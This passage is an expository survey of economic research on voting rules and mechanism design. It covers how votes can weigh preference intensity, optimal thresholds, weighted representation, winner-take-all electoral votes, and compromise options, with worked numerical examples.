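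Bierbrauer and Hellwig's proof assumes that members of a coalition cannot pay each other. They think some voting rules would probably fail if members could, but they expect side payments to matter less in large groups, where each member would prefer to let others pay.

### How much the odds are worth

John Ledyard and Thomas Palfrey defended voting without requiring strategy-proofness. According to Perez-Nievas's *Interim Efficient Mechanisms for Public Decision Making in a Discrete Framework* (2000), they showed in 1994 that when people have only two possible values, a majority vote that taxes the two sides differently can achieve any interim efficient result. For some welfare weights, the vote needs no taxes. With more than two values, Perez-Nievas finds that people must also be able to pay a higher tax for a heavier vote.

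In 2002 Ledyard and Palfrey showed that simple votes come close to efficient provision in large groups. Suppose a project costs 1 per household, and each household's value is uniform between 0 and 3, so that on average two-thirds of households gain from it. With a hundred households, both the utilitarian rule and a majority vote lead to the project being built more than 999 times in a thousand. But a designer who knew these odds could build it without asking anyone. When a group is large, its members' types are independent and the designer knows their distribution, a vote usually adds little to what the designer already knows.

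Whoever sets a voting threshold needs to know the odds, even though the voters do not, and the vote may also fail to supply that information. Suppose half of a city will support a project whether the supporters would gain 10 on average and the opponents lose 2, or the supporters would gain 2 and the opponents lose 10. The vote looks the same in both cases. Clarke's mechanism reveals which case holds, and people in a large city pay almost nothing under it, because hardly anyone changes the decision alone. Drexl and Kleiner prove that in cases like this, the mechanism does better than any voting threshold once the population is large enough.

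A designer with rough knowledge of the odds can use it to choose the price, voting threshold or penalty in a robust rule. If the guess is wrong, the decisions get worse, but people still have no reason to lie. With a bet or an expected-externality payment, a wrong guess can also destroy the incentive to be honest. Critics can still reasonably say that robust rules waste welfare by ignoring some of what designers usually know. For some distributions, posted prices do much worse than the second-best rule.

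Strategy-proofness may also be stronger than what is needed to meet Wilson's objection. Bierbrauer and Hellwig mention an argument by Tilman Börgers and Doug Smith that a designer who does not know people's beliefs needs a rule that can be specified without knowing them, though the outcome may still depend on them. A double auction is such a rule, because beliefs affect the traders' bids but not the rule itself. It works well in large markets, but a single buyer and seller may settle on a bad equilibrium, so a posted price is easier to defend in that case.

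## With two options and no payments, can a vote take account of intensity?

Citizens who vote on a smoking ban or a new road usually pay nothing for their votes. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock complained in 1962 that majority rule "ignores the varying intensities of preference among the separate voters". With two options, independent types and no payments, asking voters how much they care is almost useless, even for a designer who knows the distribution of types.

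### Why only the side counts

Let *P*(*r*) be the probability that the three neighbours build the playground if one of them reports *r* and the other two report honestly. A neighbour with value *v* who reports *r* expects utility *v* × *P*(*r*). If *v* is positive, she wants *P*(*r*) to be as large as possible, whether the playground is worth 2 or 5 to her. If reporting +5 gave a better chance than reporting +2, a neighbour with value +2 would report +5.

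So under an incentive-compatible rule, every report in favour must give the same chance *c*⁺ of a playground, and every report against must give a single chance *c*⁻. And *c*⁺ can't be smaller than *c*⁻, or supporters would pretend to be opponents. Conversely, any rule that meets these conditions is incentive compatible. Schmitz and Tröger (2010) prove this for independent types in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*.

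The envelope formula leads to the same conclusion. It requires an honest neighbour's expected utility to rise with her value at the rate *P*(*v*). Without payments, her expected utility is *v* × *P*(*v*), which rises at the rate *P*(*v*) + *v* × *P*′(*v*). The two rates agree only if *P*′(*v*) = 0 for every value other than 0. Without payments, a keen supporter cannot give up money for a better chance, and she can make no other sacrifice that a mild supporter would refuse to make.

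The decision can still depend on intensities in particular cases, as an example from Schmitz and Tröger shows. Two people each have a value of −2, −1, 1 or 2, all equally likely. They adopt a reform if both favour it, toss a coin if their values add up to zero, and otherwise reject it. If a supporter has a value of 2, they toss a coin when the opponent's value is −2 but reject the reform when it is −1. Yet a supporter gets the reform with probability 5/8 whether she reports 1 or 2, and an opponent gets it with probability 1/8 whether he reports −1 or −2. Each person would therefore have the same expected utility under a rule that ignored intensities and adopted the reform with probability 1/4 whenever the two disagreed.

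We can do the same with any incentive-compatible rule. For each possible set of supporters, we calculate the probability that the rule adopts the reform when exactly those people favour it, and we replace the rule with a lottery that adopts the reform with that probability. Nobody's *c*⁺ or *c*⁻ changes, so every type of every person expects the same utility as before. Asking people only which side they are on can therefore achieve the same expected utilities as also asking how much they care.

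### The best vote

Among rules that ask only for sides, the best one is easy to find. Suppose person *i* gains *a*ᵢ on average when she favours the reform and loses *b*ᵢ on average when she opposes it. Given who is on which side, the reform raises the expected total if the supporters' *a*ᵢ add up to more than the opponents' *b*ᵢ. Adding the supporters' *b*ᵢ to both sides turns this into

Σ (*a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ) over supporters > Σ *b*ᵢ over everybody.

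Each person's vote thus has a fixed weight, *a*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, and the reform passes if the votes in favour have enough total weight to meet a fixed threshold. An extra vote in favour never hurts the reform, so the rule is even strategy-proof. This is the weighted majority rule of Kim and Azrieli. They also proved that an incentive-compatible rule is efficient at the interim stage if and only if it is a weighted majority rule, though its weights may differ from the utilitarian ones.

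Each neighbour's stake averages 3.5 whichever option they prefer, so their votes have equal weight and majority rule is best. Each neighbour expects 0.875 from it, which is the second-best without payments. The first-best is 0.906, so private information lowers what each expects by about 3 per cent.

If people differ in their average stakes, equal votes are no longer best. Suppose one neighbour lives next to the lot and gains or loses 5 on average, while two others live farther away and each gain or lose 2. Each is equally likely to be for or against. The near neighbour's average stake of 5 exceeds the other two's combined 4, so she should decide alone. The expected total is then 2.5, compared with 2.25 under majority rule. She gets her way even when she barely cares and the other two care a great deal.

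Political scientists had derived majority rule by similar reasoning decades earlier. In 1969 Douglas Rae compared voting rules by how often a person who does not yet know her opinions can expect the group to agree with her, and Michael Taylor proved the corresponding theorem for majority rule the same year. They and their immediate successors assumed that everyone cares equally and compared only rules with different voting thresholds. Schmitz and Tröger let intensities differ and considered every incentive-compatible rule that treats people alike. They found that majority rule is still best if types are independent and neither option has a prior advantage.

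With such symmetry, people still agree on which rule is best after learning their types, at least among incentive-compatible rules that treat all people alike and both options alike. Under any such rule, every neighbour has the same probability, *c*⁺, of getting her preferred outcome, however much she cares. Majority rule satisfies as many people as possible in every case, so it gives each neighbour the highest possible *c*⁺, which is 3/4 here.

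### When opponents care more

If people are alike in advance but opponents care more than supporters, votes should count equally and the threshold for passing the reform should be above half. With *n* voters, the formula requires more than *n* × *b*/(*a* + *b*) votes. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* (Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of five people who each gain 2 euros from a project with probability 2/3 and lose 5 euros with probability 1/3. Since 5 × 5/7 is about 3.6, the project should need four votes.

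| Votes needed | Expected total (euros) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1.56 |
| 2 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 1.32 |

Simple majority rule would lose more than half of the possible gain, because three winners gain 6 euros together while two losers lose 10.

The probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 affect the expected totals but not the best threshold. The vote reveals how many supporters there are, so the number the group expected no longer matters. A designer therefore needs to know only how much the average opponent cares relative to the average supporter.

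People find it hard to work out the best threshold. Engelmann and colleagues asked 130 participants to choose thresholds for groups of five in 21 such problems, before they knew their own values. Participants chose higher thresholds when opponents of the project had more to lose, but not by enough. On average, they required 2.3 votes when the best threshold was one, and 3.9 when it was five. Only one participant chose the best threshold every time.

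Many participants also reacted to the irrelevant probabilities. When supporters gained 2.50 euros and opponents lost 2.50, the best threshold was three votes whatever the probabilities. Participants chose 3.0 on average when gains and losses were equally likely, 2.4 when a gain had a probability of 2/3, and 3.7 when a loss had a probability of 2/3.

These choices would have cost the groups 38 per cent of the possible gains if everyone then voted selfishly. Where unanimity was the best rule, a group could have expected to gain 0.53 euros, but the chosen thresholds led to an expected loss of 0.94 euros. Attachment to majority rule does not seem to explain the errors, because participants chose it only about a third of the time even when it was best. The problems may have been too difficult to solve without practice or feedback. People who write real constitutions have even less information,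 since nobody tells them the distribution of gains and losses.

### How much a vote can lose

The neighbours lose little under majority rule because their stakes are fairly similar. *Garbled Elections* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2006) found that even the best threshold does worst when each person is either affected as much as possible or hardly at all, because the many who hardly care then outvote the few who care a lot.

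An approximation for large groups shows how bad this can get. Suppose supporters and opponents are equally likely and care equally on average. The sum of many independent values is then typically proportional to √E[*v*²], while the part of it that a vote can detect is proportional to E|*v*|. Compared with a coin toss, majority rule therefore secures a share of about

E|*v*| / √E[*v*²]

of the first-best gain. With values of +5, +2, −2 and −5, this is 3.5/3.81, or 92 per cent. But if 1 per cent of people have a value of +100 or −100 and everyone else is almost indifferent, it is 1/10.

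The share approaches zero if the strong feelings become rarer and more extreme as the population grows. But Schmitz and Tröger proved that if values have a known limit and their average is not close to zero, the best threshold is nearly efficient in large groups, as in Ledyard and Palfrey's example.

By the lemma, redesigning the ballot would not help in the bad cases without some payment or penalty. Kwiek finds that even when a designer can impose penalties, the best rule is still a form of weighted majority.

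### When types are correlated

The lemma can fail if voters' preferences are correlated. Two supporters with different intensities may then expect different reports from the other voters, and so disagree about which report of their own gives the reform the best chance.

In a simplified version of an example from Schmitz and Tröger, three people face one of two equally likely situations. In the first, each has a value of −1 with probability 0.9 and +3 with probability 0.1. In the second, the signs are reversed, so each has a value of +1 with probability 0.9 and −3 with probability 0.1. Most people therefore care mildly and agree with each other. When the vote is two to one, the dissenter probably has 3 at stake and the other two only 1 each, so the minority should usually win.

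A strategy-proof rule that treats people alike can let a lone opponent block the reform by requiring unanimity, or let a lone supporter pass it by requiring only one vote. It cannot do both, because gaining a supporter must not lower the reform's chance of passing. No such rule does better here than following a unanimous vote and otherwise tossing a coin. This is an example of what Schmitz and Tröger call a weak majority rule, which tosses a coin unless one side has enough votes. If people are alike and neither option starts with an advantage, some weak majority rule is at least as good as any other strategy-proof rule.

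An incentive-compatible rule can do better by adopting the reform if an odd number of people favour it. One person then defeats the other two when they both disagree with her, whichever side she is on, while a unanimous group still gets its way. Honesty is best because a supporter gets the reform exactly when the other two agree with each other, which has probability 0.82. If she pretended to be an opponent, she would get it only when they disagreed.

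| Rule | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Majority rule | 1.04 |
| Coin toss unless unanimous | 1.10 |
| Odd number of supporters | 1.15 |
| First-best | 1.29 |

Schmitz and Tröger left open whether the best rule with correlated types might need to ask for intensities. In this simplified version it does. Reports of −1 and +3 occur only in the first situation, so any two reports that fit the same situation show which one the group is in. The rule can then require one vote for the reform in the first situation and three in the second. This achieves the first-best, and nobody can gain by lying, because the other two reports reveal the situation anyway. But like Cremer and McLean's bets, the rule requires the designer to know exactly how types are correlated. The odd-number rule is also fragile, because a supporter who expected the other two to disagree with each other would lie.

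Correlation usually takes a simpler form, in which a person who strongly favours a reform has more reason to expect that others favour it too. A burglary, for instance, might make all the neighbours value street lights more. Schmitz and Tröger proved that majority rule is still the best strategy-proof rule under a precise version of this condition, called affiliation.

But people may no longer agree about it after learning their types. Suppose that in one situation each of three people favours the reform with probability 0.9, and in the other each opposes it with probability 0.9. Someone who is only just in favour learns almost nothing about the situation from her own value. She has an 18 per cent chance of being in a majority of two and a 41 per cent chance of being outvoted by the other two. She would therefore rather toss a coin than follow the majority whenever the vote is not unanimous.

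### Equal votes for unequal people

Many groups must count everyone's vote equally even though some members usually have more at stake. A homeowners' association, for example, may have to give each member an equal say over a swimming pool that matters much more to some of them. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025) found that asking members about intensity can help in such groups, even if types are independent.

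In the example, two members have high stakes and value a reform at 10 or −100. The third has low stakes and values it at 1 or −1. Each member's two values are almost equally likely, with a tiny chance that the member has one of the others' values instead. If the rule can only count supporters, it should require unanimity, because a lone opponent is a high-stakes member about two-thirds of the time. The expected total value is then close to 1/8 × (10 + 10 + 1) = 21/8, or about 2.6.

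Azrieli and colleagues compare this with a rule that responds to the reported values but not to who reported them.

| Reports, in any order | Unanimity rule | Rule that uses intensities |
|---|---|---|
| All in favour | Reform | Reform |
| 10, 10, −1 | No reform | Reform |
| 1, 1, −100 | No reform | Reform |
| −100, −100, −100 | No reform | Reform |
| Anything else | No reform | No reform |

The second row adds 1/8 × (10 + 10 − 1) = 19/8 to the expected total, which brings it to 5. The next two rows are needed to keep people honest. They look absurd, but they almost never apply when everyone is honest. The last exception makes the chance of the reform 1/4 whatever a low-stakes member at −1 reports. Without it, she would report −100 and block the reform. Similarly, the third row gives a high-stakes member who happens to be at 1 the same chance of the reform, 1/2, whether she reports 1 or 10.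 Without that row, she would report 10.

The lemma still holds, because a stronger report never improves anybody's chances. The rule detects which members *usually* have a lot at stake. It gives those members all the influence, just as a weighted majority rule would if the association could give them heavier votes. The expected total is as large as under that rule.

Azrieli and colleagues proved that with only two voters, taking account of intensities never helps, and the best rule always requires either one vote or two. With three or more voters, intensities help for some distributions. But the rule that uses them is fragile because it relies on everyone knowing these distributions, and it is not strategy-proof. If the law allows it, an association that knows which members have high stakes could more easily give them heavier votes in its bylaws.

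### Votes by representatives

Countries and states often vote through a single representative, whose yes or no doesn't show how divided their people are. In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) found that if preferences are independent across countries, each representative's vote should have a weight equal to the net benefit that the country's people can expect when their representative's side wins.

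Two countries have one citizen each and a third has three. Each citizen gains 1 if their preferred option wins and loses 1 otherwise, and both options are equally popular. The votes of the two small countries have a weight of 1. In the large one, the citizens agree with probability 1/4, for a net benefit of 3, and split two to one with probability 3/4, for a net benefit of 1. The average is 1.5, so any two countries should be able to outvote the third. This gives an expected total of 1.75, compared with 1.5 if weights are proportional to population and the large country always decides. (A direct vote by all five citizens would give 1.875.)

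How weights should grow with population depends on how citizens' opinions are related. Barberà and Jackson divide each country into blocks of people who think alike, and assume that different blocks' opinions are independent. If all blocks are the same size, a larger country has more of them, and their disagreements partly cancel out. Its weight should then grow roughly with the square root of its population, so a country four times as large gets about twice the weight. If every country has the same number of blocks, weights should be proportional to population.

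In the early 2000s the European Union had two competing proposals for voting in its Council of Ministers. The Nice Treaty gave larger countries less than proportional weight and required 73.9 per cent of the weighted votes. The draft Constitution proposed proportional weights and a threshold of 65 per cent. Barberà and Jackson found that the two sets of weights match the two versions of their block model, so the choice between them depends on how opinions are distributed. By the threshold formula, 73.9 per cent is right if opponents of a change have 2.8 times as much at stake as supporters, and 65 per cent is right if they have 1.9 times as much.

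### The winner-take-all dilemma

A state that controls several votes could show how divided its voters are by splitting those votes. But in American presidential elections, all but two states give all their electoral votes to the statewide winner. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2022) explain this in *The Winner-Take-All Dilemma* by the same incentive that leads the neighbours to exaggerate. If 51 per cent of a state's voters prefer one candidate, then on balance the state gains from that candidate's victory and should give them all its votes, whatever the other states do.

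Yet if no state has half the total weight, some other arrangement makes every state better off than winner-take-all does. An efficient decision must follow a weighted sum of the states' margins. Suppose one state leans heavily towards the first candidate, another leans slightly towards the second, and voters in every other state are almost evenly split. The first candidate should win. If the strengths of the two leanings are swapped, the second should win. Winner-take-all produces the same electoral votes in both cases, so it elects the wrong candidate in one of them.

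Kikuchi and Koriyama illustrate the problem with three states that have 29, 29 and 3 electoral votes. Each state's margin is equally likely to be anything from a unanimous vote for one candidate to a unanimous vote for the other. The table shows the average voter's expected utility when a win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

| State | Winner-take-all | Votes split in proportion | National popular vote | Margins count equally |
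|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.343 | 0.271 |
| New York | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.271 |
| Wyoming | 0.250 | 0.034 | 0.008 | 0.271 |

A national popular vote gives the highest average across all voters, but Wyoming would lose almost all its influence. Only the last arrangement, which gives each state's percentage margin the same weight, is better than winner-take-all for all three.

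When there are many states, splitting votes in proportion is better for every state than winner-take-all, provided that the states' margins are independent and follow the same symmetric distribution. Winner-take-all then secures only a share of what proportional splitting does. This share is calculated as it is for majority rule in a large group, but with margins in place of values, and it is 87 per cent if margins are evenly distributed. Kikuchi and Koriyama's simulations with the actual electoral votes of the fifty states and the District of Columbia also favour proportional splitting for all of them.

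No state gains by changing alone, however. In 2004 Colorado's voters rejected a proposal to split the state's electoral votes, with only 34 per cent in favour. The states' margins are public, so the states could agree to split their votes in proportion and check that everyone complied. Individual voters lack this option because nobody can check whether a neighbour is at +2 or +5.

### Voters who are unsure of their own interests

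All these results assume that voters at least know which side they are on. Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025), in *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, study voters who must spend time or effort to find out. A single vote rarely changes the result, so voters have little reason to do so, and their mistakes may not cancel out.

We can adapt one of their examples to a town's vote on a bypass that would benefit 40 per cent of households and harm the other 60 per cent by the same amount. The council writes to each household to say whether it would benefit. The letters are accurate half the time; otherwise, every household receives good news. A household with good news still has a 4/7 chance of benefiting, so it votes in favour. The town therefore approves the bypass unanimously half the time, when it would do better always to reject it without a vote.

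Camara and colleagues propose that each person predict the margin before voting and earn a reward for accuracy. A household with good news can't tell whether everyone received the same letter. If it studies the plans and finds that the bypass would harm it, it knows that the letters were wrong and that many neighbours are about to vote in favour by mistake. It can then predict the margin more accurately, and it also votes against the bypass. As long as many people still rely on the letters, a large enough reward makes studying the plans worthwhile.

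The reward is for predictions, not votes, so a majority still decides the vote. Under strong simplifying assumptions, this scheme chooses the nearly efficient option in its best equilibria. In every equilibrium, it does at least as well as choosing the option that looked better before anyone learned anything, which ordinary voting does not guarantee.

To obtain these guarantees, Camara and colleagues assume that people can discover their own values at some finite cost, and that the organiser can recruit as many voters as needed and pay rewards as large as needed. They leave open how well betting works when rewards are limited.

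## Do three or more options leave room for intensity?

With two options and no payments, a vote can respond only to which side people are on. With a third option, it can also respond to how strongly they feel, because a neighbour can accept a smaller chance of her favourite in return for a larger chance of a compromise, and whether she wants to depends on how much she values the compromise. The first-best still cannot be achieved, but the second-best can come very close to it.

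### Two impossibility theorems

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved the best-known result about voting with three or more options. If a rule doesn't use chance, can choose any of at least three options and has to work for every possible set of rankings, it is strategy-proof only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one particular person always gets her favourite.

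Incentive compatibility is a weaker requirement than strategy-proofness. But Kikuchi and Koriyama proved that without payments, a rule is both ex ante efficient and incentive compatible only if it is dictatorial. The theorem covers any number of people and options, and it allows the rule to use intensities and chance. Types can be correlated in any way, as long as they vary continuously and every combination of values is possible. (The three voters with correlated types who reached the first-best in a two-option vote could do so only because some combinations never occurred.)

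The proof of the theorem uses the fact that an ex ante efficient rule picks the option with the largest weighted sum of utilities. If the rule is not dictatorial, at least two people have positive weight, so at least one of them has no more than half of the total. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, and three options are worth 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 to this person, she can report 1, 0.5 and 0 instead. Raising the number for her favourite can change the decision only in favour of that option, and lowering the number for her worst option can change it only to something she likes better. So she never loses by exaggerating. Since the others have at least as much weight as she does, there is always some chance that the exaggeration changes the decision, so she gains on average.

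This argument applies only to the top and bottom of a person's scale. She has no such simple reason to misreport where the middle option falls, and a second-best rule can use that.

### Paying with probability

Suppose a person's favourite option is worth 1 to her, her worst is worth 0, and the middle one is worth θ, which only she knows. In an example from Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016), in *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, a person who reports *r* gets her favourite with probability 1/2 − *r*²/4, the middle option with probability *r*/2, and the worst option otherwise. Her expected utility is

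1/2 − *r*²/4 + θ × *r*/2,

which is largest at *r* = θ, so she reports honestly.

If she raises her report from 0.4 to 0.8, her chance of the middle option rises from 20 to 40 per cent, but her chance of her favourite falls from 46 to 34 per cent. This change raises her expected utility from 0.62 to 0.66 if she values the middle option at 0.8, but lowers it from 0.54 to 0.50 if she values it at 0.4. The lower chance of her favourite discourages exaggeration, as a monetary payment would. If the extra chance of the middle option came entirely out of the worst option, everyone would claim to value the middle one highly.

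### Two people and a compromise

Börgers and Postl studied the simplest problem of this kind. Two neighbours must choose between a playground, a flower bed and a bare lot. The first ranks them in that order and the second in the opposite order, and both know this. Each neighbour values their favourite at 1 and their worst option at 0. The flower bed is worth *t*₁ to the first neighbour and *t*₂ to the second. These two values are private and drawn independently from the same distribution between 0 and 1.

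The playground and the bare lot each give a total utility of 1, so the neighbours should plant the flower bed when *t*₁ + *t*₂ is greater than 1. When the sum is less than 1, either extreme maximizes total utility, so a rule can use the choice between them to reward honesty without lowering the total.

It turns out that this reward is never quite large enough. Suppose that values are uniform. Under the first-best rule, a neighbour at *t* gets the flower bed with probability *t*, so by the envelope formula her expected utility must rise with her value at the rate *t*. A neighbour at 1 always gets the flower bed and expects 1. A neighbour at *t* must therefore expect

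1 − (1 − *t*²)/2 = (1 + *t*²)/2,

which averages 2/3. The two neighbours need 4/3 between them, but the first-best produces only 7/6 on average.

Börgers and Postl's proof covers other distributions by building a VCG mechanism with probability in place of money. When the neighbours do not plant the flower bed, each gets their favourite with probability 1 minus the other's reported value. The first neighbour chooses between *t*₁ from the flower bed and 1 − *t*₂ without it. She prefers the flower bed exactly when *t*₁ + *t*₂ is greater than 1, so honesty is best. But without the flower bed, the two probabilities add up to 2 − *t*₁ − *t*₂, which is more than the possible total of 1. By payoff equivalence, any incentive-compatible first-best rule would need the same probabilities on average, so no such rule exists.

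Unequal weights make the problem worse. If the first neighbour's utility counts for more, the first-best rule never chooses the second neighbour's favourite. The second neighbour then has no chance of getting his favourite that he could give up in exchange for the flower bed, so he always claims to love the flower bed.

### Why the loss is so small

Börgers and Postl computed the second-best rule numerically, giving each neighbour 80 evenly spaced possible values. With equal weights and uniformly distributed values, the rule chooses the flower bed in almost exactly the right cases. The exception is when one neighbour values the flower bed at less than about 0.08. The rule then chooses one of the extremes, even if the other neighbour values the flower bed highly enough to justify it. Total utility is about 0.015 per cent below the first-best.

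This small exception is enough because honest reporting requires only certain differences in expected utility between types. The overall level depends on the neighbour whose value is 1, who always gets the flower bed under the first-best rule. Suppose that the rule instead gives her her worst option whenever the other neighbour's value is below *c*. Every type's expected utility can then fall by about *c*. The neighbours are short by 4/3 − 7/6 = 1/6 in total, so *c* has to be about 1/12. They lose a justified flower bed with probability *c*², and it would have added *c*/3 on average, so the expected loss is *c*³/3, or about 0.0002. Börgers and Postl calculated that the best rule of exactly this shape has *c* = 0.087 and loses 0.019 per cent.

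They compared this with a public-goods problem in which the neighbours can pay money and either can refuse to take part. If the neighbours don't agree, they toss a coin between the playground and the bare lot, and the toss is worth 0.5 to each of them. The flower bed has the same values as before and costs 1 in total.

| | Compromise without money | Public good with voluntary participation |
|---|---|---|
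| When the second-best rule plants the flower bed | *t*₁ + *t*₂ > 1, unless either value is below about 0.08 | *t*₁ + *t*₂ > 1.25 |
| Loss as a share of total utility | 0.015% | 2.23% |
| Loss as a share of what the flower bed can add | 0.1% | 15.6% |

The last row shows the difference better, because the neighbours would have a total utility of 1 even without the flower bed. A buyer and a seller with uniform values also lose 15.6 per cent, and they too have to give up every deal that would gain them less than 1/4.

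The right to refuse causes the larger loss. A neighbour who values the flower bed at 0 must expect a utility of at least 0.5, or she would insist on the coin toss. In the uniform case, an incentive-compatible first-best rule, if one existed, would give her exactly 0.5, so there is no room to lower everyone's utility. The only remedy is to reduce the differences between types, which means planting the flower bed less often. In the compromise problem she cannot refuse, and she expects only about 0.42 under the rule with *c* = 0.087. The limit in that problem is that nobody can give up more probability than they have, which is much less restrictive.

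Börgers and Postl tried 100 distributions of values and never found a loss above 0.025 per cent with equal weights. With unequal weights, the loss can reach about 5 per cent. These figures are encouraging, but they depend on the designer knowing the distribution of values and on the neighbours knowing each other's rankings. The rule would also be hard to explain, because the probabilities it assigns to the two extremes follow no obvious pattern.

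### A choice between two ballots

Voters usually do not know each other's rankings. Kim (2013), in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, studied this case, assuming that voters' types are independent and that the options look alike in advance, so every ranking is equally likely.

An ordinal rule uses only rankings. Kim showed that the best ordinal rule gives each option a score for its place in a voter's ranking, equal to the average utility of an option in that place. If the middle of three options is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1, the scores are 1, 1/2 and 0, which is the Borda count. Voters have no reason to misreport their rankings. Each voter considers all the options equally likely to be ahead among the other voters, so she does best by giving the most points to her favourite and the fewest to her least favourite.

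Kim then proved that some incentive-compatible rule does better than every ordinal rule if there are at least five voters with the same distribution of types. In a smaller example with two voters and three options, each voter ranks the options and chooses between two ballots. Both ballots give the favourite 1 point and the worst option 0, but the first gives the middle option 0.85 points and the second gives it 0.35. Voters who value the middle option at more than 1/√2 (about 0.71) choose the first ballot, and the rest choose the second. The table compares this rule with others when ties are broken at random.

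| Rule | Expected total for two voters |
|---|---|
| Plurality (one point for the favourite) | 1.500 |
| Borda count | 1.583 |
| Choice between two ballots | 1.625 |
| First-best | 1.639 |

The extra ballot recovers three-quarters of what the Borda count loses.

The cut-off of 1/√2 makes honesty optimal. Let β be the cut-off, and consider a voter who values the middle option at exactly β. Her choice of ballot matters in two equally likely cases. If the other voter has the same top two options in reverse order, the first ballot makes her half as likely again to lose her favourite to the middle option, in the sense that it shifts a probability of 1/2 from one to the other. This costs her (1 − β)/2. If the other voter has the opposite ranking and chooses the second ballot, which happens with probability β, the first ballot gives her the middle option instead of a coin toss between her best and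 her worst. This gains her β − 1/2. She is indifferent when

(1 − β)/2 = β × (β − 1/2),

which gives β² = 1/2. Voters who value the middle option more than this prefer the first ballot, and those who value it less prefer the second.

Roger Myerson had already used this two-ballot form in 2002 to describe several familiar rules. If both ballots give the middle option 0 points, the rule is plurality, and if both give it 1/2, it is the Borda count. If one gives it 0 and the other gives it 1, the rule is approval voting, in which people vote for as many options as they like. Approval voting therefore also responds to intensity, though its two scores may not be the best ones.

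Kim did not find the second-best rule. With more than three options, his improved rule uses intensities only when all voters have the same top three, so it probably misses much of the possible gain.

The assumption that options look alike also matters. Suppose nearly everyone ranks option A last, but one voter likes A slightly more than B and much more than C. Under the Borda count, she may do better to put B first, because the real contest is between B and C. Dipjyoti Majumdar and Arunava Sen proved in 2004 that this problem is general. For almost all independent beliefs, if a rule uses only rankings, involves no chance and respects unanimous favourites, and honesty is best for every set of utilities that fits a voter's ranking, then the rule must be dictatorial.

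### Does continuity rule out intensity?

Ehlers, Majumdar, Mishra and Sen reached a conclusion that seems to contradict Kim's. They proved that if an incentive-compatible rule satisfies a certain continuity condition, a person can affect each option's chances only through her ranking of the options.

The proof has two steps. Doubling all of a person's utilities leaves her preferences among lotteries unchanged. Ehlers and colleagues show that an incentive-compatible rule must then give her the same chances as before, except perhaps for a negligible set of types, and ordinary continuity removes these exceptions. This already excludes some natural rules, such as choosing each option with probability proportional to its total utility. But it allows a rule to respond to how a person's middle option compares with her best and worst.

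The second step uses a stronger condition, uniform continuity, which requires types that are close enough together to have close chances, with the same standard of closeness everywhere. Suppose one person values three options at 1, 0.8 and 0, and another values them at 1, 0.2 and 0. If all these utilities are divided by a million, neither person's chances change, by the first step. But the two people's utilities are now almost identical, so uniform continuity requires their chances to be almost identical too. Dividing by ever larger numbers shows that their chances must have been the same from the start.

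The result therefore depends on people who are almost indifferent between all the options. Kim's model excludes them by setting everyone's best option at 1 and their worst at 0. Kim's rule also jumps when a voter crosses the cut-off between ballots, but the smooth schedule with probabilities 1/2 − *r*²/4 and *r*/2 uses intensity without a jump. It is continuous and violates only the uniform version.

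Ehlers and colleagues defend continuity by arguing that small changes in people's reports should not greatly change the outcome. If someone is nearly indifferent, a small mistake in her report could change the lottery a lot, but she would hardly mind, though other people might. *Ordinality in Random Allocation* (2025) describes uniform continuity as a strong property. The theorem is better read as showing what it would take to justify using only rankings than as showing that intensities are useless.

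### Options in a natural order

Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to rules that must handle every possible ranking. When the options have a natural order, such as small, medium and large budgets, many rankings are unlikely. Preferences are single-peaked if each person has a favourite and likes the other options less the farther they are from it in either direction. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that strategy-proof rules need not be dictatorial when preferences are single-peaked. One such rule chooses the median favourite, and others add a fixed number of imaginary voters before taking the median.

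Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2014), in *Optimal Voting Rules*, looked for the best of these rules by the utilitarian standard. They found that a parliament can carry out any of them through successive voting, which most European parliaments already use. Members vote yes or no on each option in turn, and the first option to get enough votes wins. Parliaments usually require the same majority at every stage, but Gershkov and colleagues let the required majority fall from one option to the next.

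Suppose 25 councillors are choosing a small, medium or large park. Each councillor's utility from a park is a linear function of a private type, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Those below 0.3 prefer the small park, those above 0.7 the large one, and the rest the medium one. Under the best rule, the council adopts the small park if at least 18 councillors vote for it. If it fails, the medium park needs only 8 votes, and if that fails too, the council builds the large one.

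If 14 councillors prefer the small park and 11 the large one, simple majority rule chooses the small park. Under the best rule, the small park falls four votes short, so its 14 supporters then vote for the medium park, which wins. This is better on average, because the other 11 would lose more from a small park than the 14 would lose from a medium one.

Each threshold comes from the same calculation as in a two-option vote. When the choice moves from one option to the next, people whose types are below the cut-off lose an average of *ℓ*, and those above it gain an average of *g*. The earlier option should win if its share of the votes is at least *g*/(*ℓ* + *g*). In the example, this threshold is 0.7 for the small park and 0.3 for the medium one. Gershkov and colleagues give conditions under which the thresholds decrease along the order, as the procedure requires.

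Falling thresholds also make it safe to vote sincerely. A councillor who prefers the medium park gains nothing by voting for the small one. If her vote would be the eighteenth, 17 others support the small park, and they will all support the medium one at the next stage, so it will pass with her vote.

When the German parliament chose the seat of government in 1991, it had 658 members and four options, which allows 47,698,420 possible rules, each with a different set of thresholds. The formula finds the best one from the distribution of preferences alone. That rule approaches the first-best as the population grows, but so would choosing the option that looks best in advance, without a vote.

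Like a weighted majority rule, successive voting builds in average intensities, which it does through its thresholds, but it does not measure how strongly any particular person feels. Gershkov and colleagues left open whether a rule could do better by using chance, or by requiring only that honesty be best on average.

### How much can rankings lose?

All these second-best rules require knowledge of the odds. Computer scientists have studied how much welfare a rule can guarantee without it. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) defines a rule's distortion as the largest possible ratio of the best option's total utility to the rule's expected total utility. A distortion of 2 means the rule's expected total is always at least half of the best option's.

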